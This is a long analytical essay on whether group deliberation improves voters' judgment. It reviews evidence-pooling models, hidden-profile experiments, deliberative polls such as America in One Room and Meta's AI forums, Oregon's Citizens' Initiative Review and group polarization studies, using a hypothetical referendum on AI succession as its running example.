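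Discussion has little to add when a group's members start with entirely separate evidence. If nine voters each know one source that nobody else knows, each is right 69 per cent of the time and the majority is right about 89 per cent of the time. Someone who knew all nine sources would be right 93 per cent of the time. Sharing nearly all the sources still helps, but sharing only some can give those sources too much weight in a vote where each would otherwise have counted once. Dietrich and Spiekermann point out that this is essentially Condorcet's setting. They argue that his classic theorem has made deliberation look less useful than it is, because real voters rarely have separate evidence.

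Pooling evidence can also mislead a group whose members share very little but absorb nearly everything they hear. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's scenario, each voter shares each source she knows with probability only 0.1. If each voter has, say, a 0.2 probability of starting with any given source, that source comes up in the discussion only about 17 per cent of the time. On average, the group hears less than one of its five sources. In about two-thirds of the discussions where any source comes up, only one does, and it then influences everybody.

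Discussion can mislead voters when only some of them share their evidence. In a small example, four sources have the value +1 each and a fifth has the value −3, so the evidence as a whole slightly favours "yes". Eight of the nine voters each know one of the positive sources, and the ninth knows the negative one. Without discussion, "yes" wins by eight votes to one. If only the ninth voter speaks and everyone absorbs what she says, the other eight each go from +1 to −2, and the group votes "no" unanimously. If all nine shared their evidence, each would have a total of +1 and vote "yes".

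In the remaining two situations, some sources are much easier to share or to absorb than others, so the group mainly hears or remembers the easy ones. For instance, people may remember a story about one suffering machine but forget a careful argument about what its behaviour proves.

How much these dangers affect an electorate depends on how it deliberates. Low sharing is mainly a danger in small groups. If 1,000 people took part in one discussion with the probabilities used above, about 20 of them would share each source, and all five sources would almost certainly come up. If an electorate met in thousands of separate small groups, a single source would dominate many of them, but the dominant source would differ from group to group, so none would dominate the national vote. Uneven absorption is a danger in groups of any size. If everyone takes in one source easily and hardly anyone takes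 in the other four, a very large majority follows that source and is right 69 per cent of the time, whereas the same electorate might have been right 83 per cent of the time without discussion.

Dietrich and Spiekermann recommend that everyone contribute substantially and that no source have an advantage over another. They consider it less important that everyone contribute equally. Their simulations suggest that such deliberation improves group decisions from any plausible starting point, but they have not proved this.

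### When only dissenters speak

In Dietrich and Spiekermann's basic model, whether people share a source does not depend on which side it supports. Real discussions often differ because people speak up when they think the group is about to make a mistake. Bauer and Haret's *You All Need to Hear This* (2026) studies groups in which only dissenters disclose evidence.

The evidence consists of a fixed number of equally weighted items, and the better option is the one with more items in its favour. Each person draws the same number of items at random and backs the option that most of those items support. Everyone then learns which option the majority favours. Those who disagree disclose every item that supports their own view, everyone takes these items into account, and the group votes again. This continues until no dissenter has new items to disclose.

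This example assumes a very large group and nine items of evidence, five for the better option and four for the worse one. The table shows the share of people who back the better option.

| Stage | Three items each | Five items each |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 60 per cent | 64 per cent |
| After supporters of the worse option disclose | none | 1 in 126 |
| At the end | none | everyone |

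If each person starts with three items, the better option leads at first. Its opponents then disclose their evidence, and in a large group they together hold all four items for the worse option. Everyone now knows four items on that side and at most three on the other, so the whole group switches to the worse option. Since nobody disagrees, nobody speaks, and the deliberation ends with everyone favoring the worse option.

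If each person starts with five items, the same disclosure turns most of the group against the better option. But one person in 126 drew all five items in its favour, and still counts five items for it and four against. These people are now the dissenters, so they disclose what they know, and the whole group switches back. The recovery depends on having enough people. With 100 people, there is a 45 per cent chance that nobody drew all five, and the group would then probably stay wrong.

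In both cases the majority was right before anyone spoke. Bauer and Haret show that this is almost certain in a very large group if everyone starts with an odd number of items. Deliberation therefore could not improve the result of the vote, even if it made individuals better informed. Their model is a good test of whether discussion can make a correct majority wrong, but we can learn little from it about how often discussion corrects a mistaken majority.

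The unanimous mistake also depends on people not mentioning the evidence they hold for the better option. When everyone has switched to the worse option, the group still holds all five items for the better one, but the people who know them no longer have a reason to mention them. Suppose that one person who drew three of the five listed them anyway. About one person in twelve holds the other two and would now count five items against four. These people would dissent and disclose those two, and the group would switch back to the better option.

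The order of speaking also matters. In *Deliberation and epistemic democracy*, Ding and Pivato (2021) argue that people who all want the right answer might still hold back evidence, because explaining it takes time and effort and seems pointless when the group already agrees with them. They compare two rules. Under the first, one dissenter discloses one item at a time, and opinions are counted again after each. Under the second, all dissenters disclose at once. The first rule always leads the group to the decision it would have made with all the evidence public, provided that no two members start with the same evidence, at least one member's evidence is evenly balanced, and the evidence already public favours neither side or somebody disagrees with it. Under the second rule, they can guarantee this only when at most four members have evidence that leans one way. In larger groups, so much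 evidence for one side can come out at once that nobody is left to argue for the other.

The slower rule gives the right answer when there are nine items of evidence and each person holds three, even though people's evidence overlaps. Opinion changes sides after nearly every disclosure, so each side keeps getting its turn. Once eight items are public, four for each option, a third of the group knows the ninth and backs the better option, while everyone else is undecided. *Deliberation as Evidence Disclosure* (Chingoma and Haret, 2023), which also compares simultaneous and sequential disclosure, reports that the outcome also depends on how the evidence is spread among the people.

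Equal weights are another simplification, because one decisive piece of evidence can outweigh many weak ones. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) describes three AI agents that had to predict whether commitments to a cryptocurrency sale would be between $1.8 billion and $2 billion. Two of them put the probability at 0.97 and 0.93. The third had the official sale page, which showed commitments of 276 million, and after it shared this, the other two dropped to 0.01. Bauer and Haret acknowledge that they also leave out strategic behaviour and people's ability to reject evidence.

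In this model, the side that starts behind can win whichever option the evidence favours, which is the model's most worrying feature for a ballot on AI succession. Suppose that "no" starts well ahead, as it probably would, and that each voter knows three items of evidence. Suppose also that only supporters of "yes" argue, and that together they know four items in its favour. Everyone who hears all four will switch to "yes", since nobody knows more than three items for "no". This happens even if "no" is the better option, with five items in its favour. It also happens if "yes" is better, with five items to four, and trails only because its evidence is less familiar. Bauer and Haret's simulations show the second case: groups often choose well when evidence for the better option is somewhat less prominent, because its supporters are then the ones who speak. A "no" campaign that kept presenting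 its own evidence would prevent this switch to "yes", so the danger is greatest if the leading side thinks it has already won.

### Hidden profiles

In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus had small groups of students choose between imaginary candidates for student president. They gave some facts to every member and other facts to only one. The groups often failed to choose the candidate who was best according to the full set of facts. Researchers call this kind of task a hidden profile, because members can identify the best option only by combining their information.

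A simple version has three members. All three know the same three facts supporting the worse option, and each knows a different two of the six facts supporting the better option. Each member therefore prefers the worse option, three facts to two, although the group as a whole has six facts for the better option and three for the worse. If they discuss only the facts they all know, nobody has a reason to change their mind.

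*When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 65 studies, in which groups discussed substantially more shared than unique information and solved hidden profiles far less often than groups whose members all had complete information. Probability partly explains why shared facts come up more often. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact known to five people comes up about 41 per cent of the time and a fact known to one person only 10 per cent. In Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, too, sources that are already widespread are more likely to come up and spread further.

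Motives also affect what information members share. *Bringing Everyone to the Table* (2025) describes how people prefer to share information that supports the option they already like. Some members leave the speaking to others, some are nervous about contributing dissenting facts, and some groups settle on an early favourite before considering alternatives.

These experiments confirm that people leave useful evidence unspoken, but they don't show that discussion often turns a correct majority into a mistaken one. The experimenters distribute the facts so that most members start out preferring the wrong option. A group that fails has usually kept its initial mistake, whereas in Bauer and Haret's case of three items each, discussion creates the mistake. We also can't infer from the failure rate how often real groups fail, since nobody knows how many public questions have their evidence arranged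 like a hidden profile. In a study Jonathan Woon co-wrote (2025), transcripts of group chats show both effects. Members shared factual knowledge and reasoned together, especially on difficult items, but discussion could make them less accurate when a consensus formed around a mistaken belief.

### Voters who have a reason to hide evidence

In all these models, people want the group to get the right answer. But voters with opposed values may prefer to hide some of the evidence. A cautious voter might accept AI succession only if it were nearly certain that AI systems have experiences, while a bolder one might accept it if this were merely more likely than not. If the cautious voter knows of a finding that would raise the probability to 70 per cent, she has a reason to hide it, because revealing it would lead the bolder voter to vote "yes" on evidence she considers far too weak. Peter Coughlan's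 *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (2000) showed that jurors can be expected to reveal what they know before a vote if their standards of proof are similar enough, but not if they differ widely. David Austen-Smith and Timothy Feddersen's *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* (2006) found that honest sharing is harder to sustain when a decision must be unanimous than under other rules. But in experiments, people shared more readily. Jacob Goeree and Leeat Yariv's *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation* (2011) varied whether members' interests agreed or conflicted, and whether a decision needed a simple majority, two thirds or unanimity. When participants could talk before voting, they consistently revealed their private information. Their decisions improved under all three rules, and the differences between the rules shrank.

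The participants in those experiments had only a payment at stake, and someone who believes that humanity's survival depends on the vote has a much stronger motive to hide an inconvenient fact. In a public campaign, opponents can supply much of what each side leaves out, but not evidence that only one side has, such as an AI company's unpublished tests of its own systems.

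## Evidence that organised deliberation informs voters

Groups often fail to use what their members know, because nobody mentions it or because the side that is ahead stops arguing. A moderator with a written list of arguments for both sides can prevent some of this. The political scientist James Fishkin made this part of deliberative polling, a method he and others have used in more than thirty countries.

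### How a deliberative poll runs

In a deliberative poll, organisers first survey a random sample that resembles the population, before showing participants any material. Participants then receive a briefing that an advisory committee, whose members disagree about the issues, has checked for balance and accuracy. The sample meets, usually over a long weekend, and organisers assign people at random to small groups. Moderators take each group through the arguments for and against each proposal without hinting at their own views. Each group also agrees on questions for panels of experts who disagree with one another. At the end, participants answer the same questionnaire again, in confidence. Wherever possible, a control group answers both questionnaires without receiving the briefing or joining the discussions.

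Participants never vote as a group or try to reach a consensus. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that this reduces the pressure to conform. It also lets researchers measure each person's opinion separately.

According to Fishkin and colleagues, when earlier polls tested the parts of the method separately, people who only received information changed their opinions little or not at all. Just posting everyone the briefing would therefore probably change few opinions, though it would be much cheaper. They also think that a small group gives people a reason to make an effort. One voter among millions has little incentive to study the issues because her vote has almost no effect on the result, but in a group of a dozen her views can make a difference.

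### America in One Room

In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States met in Dallas for America in One Room, a deliberative poll on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They discussed 47 proposals in groups of about 13, and all but three stayed to the end. The control group had 844 people.

The executive summary of *America in One Room* reports that participants' average score on seven knowledge questions rose from 46 to 60 per cent, or about one more correct answer, while the control group's rose by one point. The organisers took the questions from topics on the agenda, such as the number of undocumented immigrants and the tax rate on capital gains. The scores therefore measure what participants learned about those topics and are weak evidence of their grasp of politics in general.

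Some opinions changed much more than that. The table shows the percentage of all participants who supported each proposal.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Rejoin the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement | 47 | 74 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 43 | 13 |
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to live in the US | 45 | 25 |
| Raise the federal minimum wage to $15 an hour | 54 | 39 |
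| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 35 | 25 |
| Commit to the Paris climate agreement | 64 | 70 |

Support for the trade agreement rose to a majority, and support for the $15 minimum wage fell below one. The same shifts across the whole electorate would have changed the result of a referendum on either proposal. The control group's views hardly changed, so the week's news cannot explain the shifts. Participants did not simply become more loyal to their parties either. Support for the trade agreement rose from 23 to 62 per cent among Republicans, and support for the newborns' bond, which a Democratic presidential candidate had proposed, fell from 62 to 21 per cent among Democrats.

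Other deliberations have moved opinion much less. Myers and Mendelberg (2013), in *Political Deliberation*, cite two that had little effect on attitudes, one on a prominent local issue and one on gay rights. They also report Gilens's argument that the changes in deliberative polls are not large for such an intense experience. In Dallas, the two biggest shifts in the table concerned proposals that many participants had probably thought little about. AI succession would be unfamiliar to most voters too, so their opinions might change a lot. But people who see it as a matter of survival or religious faith might not change their minds at all.

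### Did the effects last?

Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, surveyed participants and the control group again ten months after the deliberation weekend. They averaged each person's answers on the 26 proposals that most divided the parties, on a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, the participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but was back up to 4.01 at the later survey. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell back to 4.34. Relative to the control group, the effect on opinions appears to have vanished after ten months.

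Fishkin and colleagues reply that it does not matter for a consultation if the effects of deliberation fade, as memories weaken and people go back to their usual friends and news sources. A consultation aims to find out what people think while the arguments are fresh. Fishkin and colleagues accept that fading matters for a national election, which would need a mass deliberation shortly beforehand. A referendum would need one too, so if "yes" to AI succession had to win two votes ten years apart, the country would have to deliberate before each one.

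The return to earlier views also makes it harder to tell which opinion was the considered one, because the averages fit two explanations. Participants may have forgotten the arguments, in which case their answers at the end of the weekend are a better guide to what they would think after full consideration. The later answers are the better guide if some participants had gone along with a friendly group and changed their minds at home.

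Other effects did last. Participants followed the 2020 presidential campaign more closely than the control group did. Ten months after the event, they were also more likely to know which party controlled each house of Congress. The weekend itself had not improved their answers to that question, so they had apparently kept learning on their own.

Just before the election, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden and 31.3 per cent for Donald Trump, a gap of 28 points. In the control group the gap was under 4 points. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to a "civic awakening" that made participants more engaged and readier to vote on policy. But before they arrived, participants were 0.33 points more liberal than the control group on the ten-point scale, and the weekend moved them left by only 0.27 points. The researchers also used the control group to build a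 model that predicts votes from people's backgrounds and earlier opinions. It was accurate for most participants, and underestimated support for Biden mainly among those near the middle of the scale. The researchers estimate that the leftward shift over the weekend made a participant only about 2 percentage points more likely to vote for Biden. Much of the gap may therefore reflect who came to Dallas, though deliberation may also have changed the votes of some people in the middle.

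### Deliberations about AI

In October 2023, Meta held a deliberative poll on 38 proposals for how AI chatbots should behave. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, report that 1,545 people took part in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, with 1,108 more in control groups. The participants met by video, and software ran the discussion by managing the queue of speakers, prompting people who had stayed silent, and taking each group through the agenda.

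The table gives the percentage of participants who answered correctly before and after. Language models are the systems that generate a chatbot's replies, and "hallucinations" are false statements that the chatbot presents as fact.

| Question | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What hallucinations are | 25.3 → 32.7 | 39.5 → 60.0 | 29.1 → 45.5 | 34.0 → 49.6 |
| How chatbots work | 38.2 → 36.5 | 43.9 → 49.4 | 40.5 → 46.8 | 29.5 → 37.3 |
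| What data language models train on | 22.9 → 27.3 | 27.7 → 41.3 | 12.9 → 21.2 | 19.5 → 24.4 |
| Average of all five questions | 29.9 → 33.6 | 36.4 → 47.8 | 35.1 → 44.6 | 40.7 → 50.1 |

Participants improved on average in every country, though only slightly in Brazil, and some of the improvement may come from seeing the same questions twice. Even after a weekend of discussion, in every country fewer than half could identify an accurate definition of how a chatbot works. Voters on AI succession would need to understand much harder things, such as what a chatbot's behaviour reveals about whether it has experiences.

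Chang and colleagues also noticed that, on questions with a single right answer, scores rose where fewer people chose "don't know". They infer that participants gained knowledge but did not necessarily give up false beliefs. The forum may therefore have left in place shared misconceptions, which can cause correlated errors.

The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact rose by between 4 and 9 points in each country, reaching 74.6 per cent in Spain and 54.4 per cent in the United States. Yet participants also grew more aware of AI's faults. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points. Among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, support for letting chatbots use people's past conversations without telling them fell by about 30 points. An AI company paid for this deliberation, chose the countries and helped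 design it, so it is fair to ask whether the briefings favoured the company.

Some of the change would have happened without discussion. Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Polarization*, compared deliberators with control groups in the 2023 forum and in an earlier one that Meta held in 2022, with 6,342 deliberators in 32 countries. People in the control groups moved closer together merely by answering the same survey twice. Deliberation had a different effect, which the researchers call opinion mixing: a change in people's order when they are ranked from the strongest opponent of a proposal to its strongest supporter. Deliberators changed places more than controls did on 97 per cent of questions in 2022 and 93 per cent in 2023. This suggests that individuals reconsidered their views rather than all drifting towards the average. But confused or careless answers would also change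 the order, so mixing does not show that people reconsidered well.

Later deliberations have asked similar questions about how AI should serve or treat people. A Meta forum in October 2024 brought together about 1,000 people from India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. According to Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum*, participants favoured human-like AI agents that respond to emotional cues, and agents that remember earlier conversations, especially if users can control this. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an October 2025 poll of 202 people from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, again with control groups. The poll covered a Colorado law on algorithms that make decisions about people, and left out generative AI systems such as chatbots.

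The Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how far AI should make decisions for them, which is closer to the question of succession. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35. Only 3.7 per cent wanted an AI to make community decisions on their behalf, and 65.8 per cent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. These answers fit the expectation that "no" would start well ahead in a vote on succession. Participants could read and vote on one another's ideas, but the project did not measure opinions before and after a discussion, so the results do not show whether deliberation would widen or narrow that lead.

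### Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review

None of these events led to a binding vote. Meta's *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* (2024) presents the company's 2023 forum as a complement to advice from experts and others. The closest precedent for deliberation before a referendum is Oregon's Citizens' Initiative Review. Citizens in Oregon can propose laws, and the whole state then votes on them. The review began as a trial in 2010, and the legislature made it a permanent part of the state's elections in 2011. For each measure under review, a panel of 20 to 24 citizens spends about four or five days questioning campaigners from both sides and independent experts. The panel then writes a short statement of its key findings and the main arguments for and against. Oregon prints the statement in the official pamphlet it sends to every voter. Organisers have also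 held unofficial reviews in Arizona, California, Colorado and Massachusetts.

Reading such a statement informs people. *Who Learns from Deliberative Minipublics?* (Ársælsson and Gastil, 2025) combined survey experiments on thirteen reviews, with more than 10,000 respondents. The panels' work increased knowledge of the measures fairly evenly across many kinds of voters, although some groups gained slightly less. A panel of two dozen people can therefore teach facts to voters who never meet them, including some who might have dismissed the same facts in a campaign advertisement.

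The statements' effect on votes is less clear. If Fishkin and colleagues are right that information without discussion rarely changes opinions, many readers will learn something and vote as they would have anyway. In 2010, 21 of the 24 panellists opposed a measure to lengthen mandatory prison sentences, but Oregon's voters passed it with about 57 per cent of the vote. Many of them may not have read the statement, and others may have read it and disagreed. In a vote on AI succession, both possibilities would limit the panel's influence, whether its judgment was wise or mistaken.

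### Are better-informed voters more likely to be right?

Researchers can score knowledge questions because they know the answers, but nobody can score a vote on AI succession this way. To conclude from the knowledge scores that deliberation raises competence, one has to assume that people who know more facts choose the right option more often.

The result of the vote can depend on this assumption. Suppose deliberation raises the share of voters who know a certain fact from 46 to 60 per cent, the same increase as in the average score in Dallas, and that voters who know it choose correctly 60 per cent of the time, while the others do so 40 per cent of the time. Average competence then rises from 0.492 to 0.52. If millions of people vote independently, a majority that was almost certain to be wrong is now almost certain to be right. But some true facts mislead voters. The fact that an AI system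 reports having feelings, for example, may mislead them if its developers trained it to say so. If voters who know the fact choose correctly only 40 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent, the same increase in knowledge lowers competence from 0.508 to 0.48, and the majority goes from right to wrong.

In many ordinary policy debates, it is reasonable to assume that informed voters judge better. Someone who knows what a trade agreement contains is probably a better judge of it than someone who doesn't. This assumption is weaker for AI succession, because most of the facts voters could learn from a briefing, such as how companies train their models, don't settle the main questions.

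Changes of opinion are no better as a test. A single poll involves only one body of evidence, so we cannot tell from it whether the Dallas participants would have responded correctly to different evidence. Myers and Mendelberg add that manipulation and prejudice can change opinions, just as good reasons can. Conversely, people may deliberate carefully and find that they were right all along. Myers and Mendelberg therefore want researchers to pay more attention to how people form their opinions.

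Goyal and colleagues analysed transcripts from an event in which 617 people from American colleges discussed political, climate and economic reforms in 116 groups. They used a language model to code 6,232 statements for the position each supported, how well the speaker justified it and whether it added anything new. Groups tended to shift towards the positions their members voiced, and the link was stronger when speakers justified what they said. Novelty made no comparable difference. Reasons seem to matter, which is encouraging, although the study had no control group and could not establish causes. But people can give good reasons for a mistaken view, and if new information matters little, discussion may do less to pool scattered evidence than its advocates hope.

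Knowledge scores also cannot distinguish between two changes that had opposite effects in the shared-signal model. A participant who answers correctly gets the same score whether she has learned to judge the evidence for herself, which would raise *p*, or remembers what an expert said and now trusts him, which would raise *c*.

Many defenders of deliberative polling do not claim that it finds the right answer. Fishkin and colleagues acknowledge that some theorists recommend deliberation because it leads to better decisions, but they offer their own method as a way to clarify the will of the people. This is a strong defence if the standard is full-consideration attitudes, the attitudes people would hold with unlimited information and reflection. A person who has heard both sides and questioned experts is surely closer to that condition than someone who has done neither, even if a weekend does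 not take her very far.

This defence can become circular, however. *DeliberationBench* (2026) proposes judging whether an AI model's influence on people's opinions is beneficial by comparing it with how opinions changed in deliberative polls. That is a sensible substitute where no agreed standard exists. But if researchers define a good change of opinion as the kind that deliberation produces, they cannot use such changes as evidence that deliberation improves opinions.

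### The people who stay at home

Deliberation might also work better on those who attend than it would on everyone else. For the 2023 Meta forum, the polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people, of whom a third said they were interested. The organisers invited 3,974 of these, and 1,545 took part, or 9.4 per cent of those interviewed. Chang and colleagues weighted the results to match each population by age, gender and education, and they consider them generalisable. This weighting cannot correct for curiosity or willingness to spend a weekend discussing chatbots. The control group does not solve the problem, because it also consisted of interested people, and 74 per cent of them completed the second survey, whereas 39 per cent of those invited to deliberate took part.

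In Dallas, the share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants than in the control group, and the share with a degree was 6 points higher. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the two groups started out much alike in other important ways. They did about equally well on five of seven general political knowledge questions, and they were equally inclined to think that people who strongly disagreed with them had good reasons. The effects on voting intention were also concentrated among participants without a college degree, which is evidence against the idea that only the well educated respond to deliberation. But that evidence comes from people who agreed to attend, and those who refuse may respond less or differently.

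### A few hundred deliberate and millions vote

Even if deliberation made every participant a better judge, it would hardly affect a referendum unless many people took part. A few hundred participants would make no visible difference to the count. Suppose that 9.4 per cent of an electorate deliberated, the same proportion as in the Meta forum, and that their support for AI succession fell by 30 points, as support for the newborns' bond did in Dallas. National support would fall by less than 3 points.

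Some defenders of organised deliberation argue that the sample can advise other voters, as Oregon's panels do. Whether this makes those voters more competent depends on how good the advice is and how selectively they follow it.

The other answer is to let far more people deliberate. In their 2021 paper, Fishkin and colleagues recall an earlier proposal for a Deliberation Day, on which large numbers of citizens would meet in small groups. They think video meetings with an automated moderator now make this more practical, since nobody has to pay for travel or hotels. In *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues ask whether people who deliberate this way become more deliberative voters. The software has already handled thousands of people, but an electorate of 100 million would need ten million groups of ten.

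Software can moderate that many groups, but experts cannot answer questions from all of them. In Dallas, a few dozen groups put their questions to panels of specialists. In a national deliberation, nearly everyone would have to watch the same few panels without being able to ask questions.

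## Convergence and polarization in discussion groups

In a national deliberation, people would do most of their talking in small groups. Some critics think such groups change opinions for reasons that have little to do with evidence. They worry in particular about homogenization, in which the spread of opinion within a group shrinks, and group polarization, in which the group's average opinion moves further toward the side it already favoured.

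In *Deliberative Distortions?* (2022), Luskin, Sood and colleagues measure homogenization and polarization using opinions scored from 0 (strongest opposition to a proposal) to 1 (strongest support). Homogenization is the standard deviation of a group's opinions before the discussion minus the standard deviation afterwards. Polarization is the change in the group's average opinion. It is positive if the average moves toward the end of the scale it was already nearer to, and negative if it moves the other way, which they call moderation.

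Suppose five people discuss AI succession, starting from opinions of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their average is 0.3, so they lean toward "no", and the standard deviation is 0.14. The table shows four ways the discussion might end.

| Opinions after the discussion | Average | Standard deviation | Homogenization | Polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2, 0.25, 0.3, 0.35, 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0 |
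| 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.14 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.1, 0.15, 0.2, 0.25, 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.1 |
| 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.14 | 0 | −0.4 |

In the first row the group only homogenizes, in the second it only polarizes, and in the third it does both. In the last row, four people who opposed succession no longer do. If "no" is the right answer, this discussion did by far the most damage, yet it counts as strong moderation because the average moved away from the end of the scale it started near.

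Many people instead use "polarization" to mean the splitting of a population into opposing camps. Both meanings appear in the 80 studies reviewed in *Deliberation and polarization* (Caluwaerts, Bernaerts and colleagues, 2023). Of the 53 studies about polarization of ideas rather than feelings toward opponents, 27 looked for movement toward one extreme and 19 for a division into two or more camps.

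### Why a group might become more extreme

By the 1970s, psychologists had found that groups often make more extreme decisions than their members would make alone, a pattern they called group polarization. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein presented it as a law in a 2002 article, *The Law of Group Polarization*, where he argued that people who lean the same way will predictably lean further that way after talking to one another.

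One explanation for polarization is that the group's pool of arguments is lopsided. Suppose the members of a group each know three arguments for "no" and one for "yes", and together they know eight for "no" and two for "yes". After they share everything, the margin in favour of "no" grows from two arguments to six for each member, without anyone reasoning badly. If the arguments are sound and independent, the members are right to be more confident, as in Dietrich and Spiekermann's model of pooled evidence. But if the pool contains few arguments for "yes" only because no supporter of "yes" was in the room, the imbalance reflects who took part, and the group is wrong to treat it as evidence for "no".

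People also compare themselves with others. They want approval, and some want to be seen as good members of the group, so they take a position slightly more extreme than the group's average. If several people do this, the average shifts and they have to move again to stay ahead of it. The group's position can shift this way without anyone offering a new argument.

Agreement can also make people more confident, and more confident people may take stronger positions. Sometimes this is reasonable. Suppose five people have studied the question independently, each is right 60 per cent of the time, and both answers seemed equally likely at the start. If all five favour "no", the probability that "no" is right is about 88 per cent. If all five took their opinion from the same article, and the article is right 60 per cent of the time, the probability is only 60 per cent. If they don't realise that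 they share a source, their agreement will make them too confident.

### The Colorado experiment

*What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) describes a study of 63 Colorado citizens from Boulder, a mostly liberal city, and Colorado Springs, a mostly conservative one. Participants discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in groups with people from their own city.

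The liberals became more liberal on all three issues, and the conservatives became more conservative. Opinions within the groups also became more alike. Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie report in the working-paper version that the division between the two cities grew significantly, so polarization increased in the everyday sense as well as the technical one.

Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2010) report in *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* that even the opinions people gave anonymously became more extreme and more alike. Participants were therefore not merely conforming in public, and a secret ballot would not have undone the change.

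The two cities moved in opposite directions on civil unions and the other two issues, so on each issue one city moved away from the right answer, even if we don't know which. This is good evidence that discussion among like-minded people doesn't reliably lead them toward the truth. But the sample was only 63 people from two cities, and the groups were like-minded by design, so the experiment doesn't show what mixed groups would have done.

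Sunstein (2009) argues that when like-minded people separate themselves from others, they can dismiss what outsiders know, so nothing interrupts the group's polarization. He thinks extreme movements, including terrorist networks, often form this way, and that the same process affects ordinary choices such as what people eat and where they live.

### Twenty-one deliberative polls

Luskin and colleagues looked for the same effects in 21 deliberative polls, which had 5,736 participants in 372 groups. Eleven of the polls were in the United States, five in Britain, and the rest in Australia, Bulgaria, China and the European Union. Each group discussed several issues, which gave 2,601 group-issue pairs.

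The groups showed very little homogenization and no general tendency to polarize. Opinions became more alike in 59.5 per cent of the pairs, but the standard deviation fell by only 0.013 on average. Groups polarized in 45.4 per cent of the pairs, so they moderated slightly more often than they polarized. The average polarization was −0.022. In a group of twenty that leans toward "yes", five people moving 0.1 toward "no" would produce a slightly bigger change than that.

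Luskin and colleagues also tested for what they call domination, in which a group moves toward the initial opinions of its men, its better-educated members or its richer members. On all three measures, groups moved toward the advantaged members in fewer than half the pairs. On average, the advantaged members and the others moved toward each other.

Participants changed their opinions by an average of 0.203 on the scale from 0 to 1, so these small figures don't simply mean that nobody changed their mind. Luskin and colleagues conclude that most of the change came from weighing arguments, because social pressure would have regularly produced homogenization, polarization and domination.

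One of the researchers, James Fishkin, created deliberative polling, so he was testing his own method, but the data are public and critics can repeat the calculations. A bigger limitation is that the analysis covers only deliberative polls. Luskin and colleagues accept that other formats sometimes produce strong effects, and suggest three reasons why theirs does not. Participants don't have to reach a joint decision, moderators discourage them from announcing which policy they prefer, and random assignment makes the groups diverse. These explanations are plausible, but the study could not test them because all the polls shared the same three features.

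The figures are also consistent with a large shared error. Although the average polarization was close to zero, the average opinion of all participants on an issue shifted by 0.092, about four times as much. Some of these shifts were toward the nearer extreme and others away from it, so they largely cancelled out in the average over issues. The average polarization could still be zero if one misleading briefing pushed every group toward "yes" on one issue and another pushed every group toward "no" on a second.

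### When polarization is an improvement

Luskin and colleagues judge a group's opinions by how far they are from those its members would hold after full consideration, so they do not assume that polarization is always bad. One-sided news, like-minded friends and other influences in ordinary life push some opinions further toward the extremes than full consideration would, and good deliberation should bring these back toward the middle. Other opinions stay close to neutral because of inattention and ignorance, and in those cases good deliberation should make people take a clearer side.

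AI succession might well be such a case. Many voters would have given it little thought, and someone who has never considered a question may answer 0.4 when full consideration would lead her to 0.1. A group of such people would polarize as their judgment improved. Similarly, according to Lindell (2023), in *Internal dynamics at work*, the political theorists Jack Knight and James Johnson think discussion can clarify what people want, and that clearer opinions may be more extreme, more moderate or unchanged.

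This weakens the case against deliberation, but it also weakens Luskin and colleagues' favourable verdict. They expect good deliberation to polarize groups about half the time, because they assume the forces pushing opinions outward and inward in ordinary life are about equally strong. On a single question, one of these forces might be much stronger. Observers who saw nearly every group move toward "no" on AI succession could not tell from that alone whether people had thought the matter through or had given in to social pressure.

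### Do moderators and briefings prevent polarization?

In *Does Enclave Deliberation Polarize Opinions?* (2015), Grönlund, Herne and Setälä tested whether good rules can restrain enclaves, groups of people who already agree. If they can, a group's composition matters less. Lindell cites the study as evidence that balanced information, trained moderators and rules for respectful discussion can reduce polarization, and Luskin and colleagues consider its results broadly similar to their own. Colorado's result is therefore not inevitable when like-minded people meet.

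Lindell supports the same conclusion with a field experiment by Esterling, Fung and Lee (2021). On 26 June 2010, AmericaSpeaks held day-long meetings about the federal budget in nineteen American cities. Nearly 3,000 people took part, usually at tables of ten, with balanced reading material and a trained moderator at each table. Before and after the discussion, they gave their opinions on six ways to cut the deficit.

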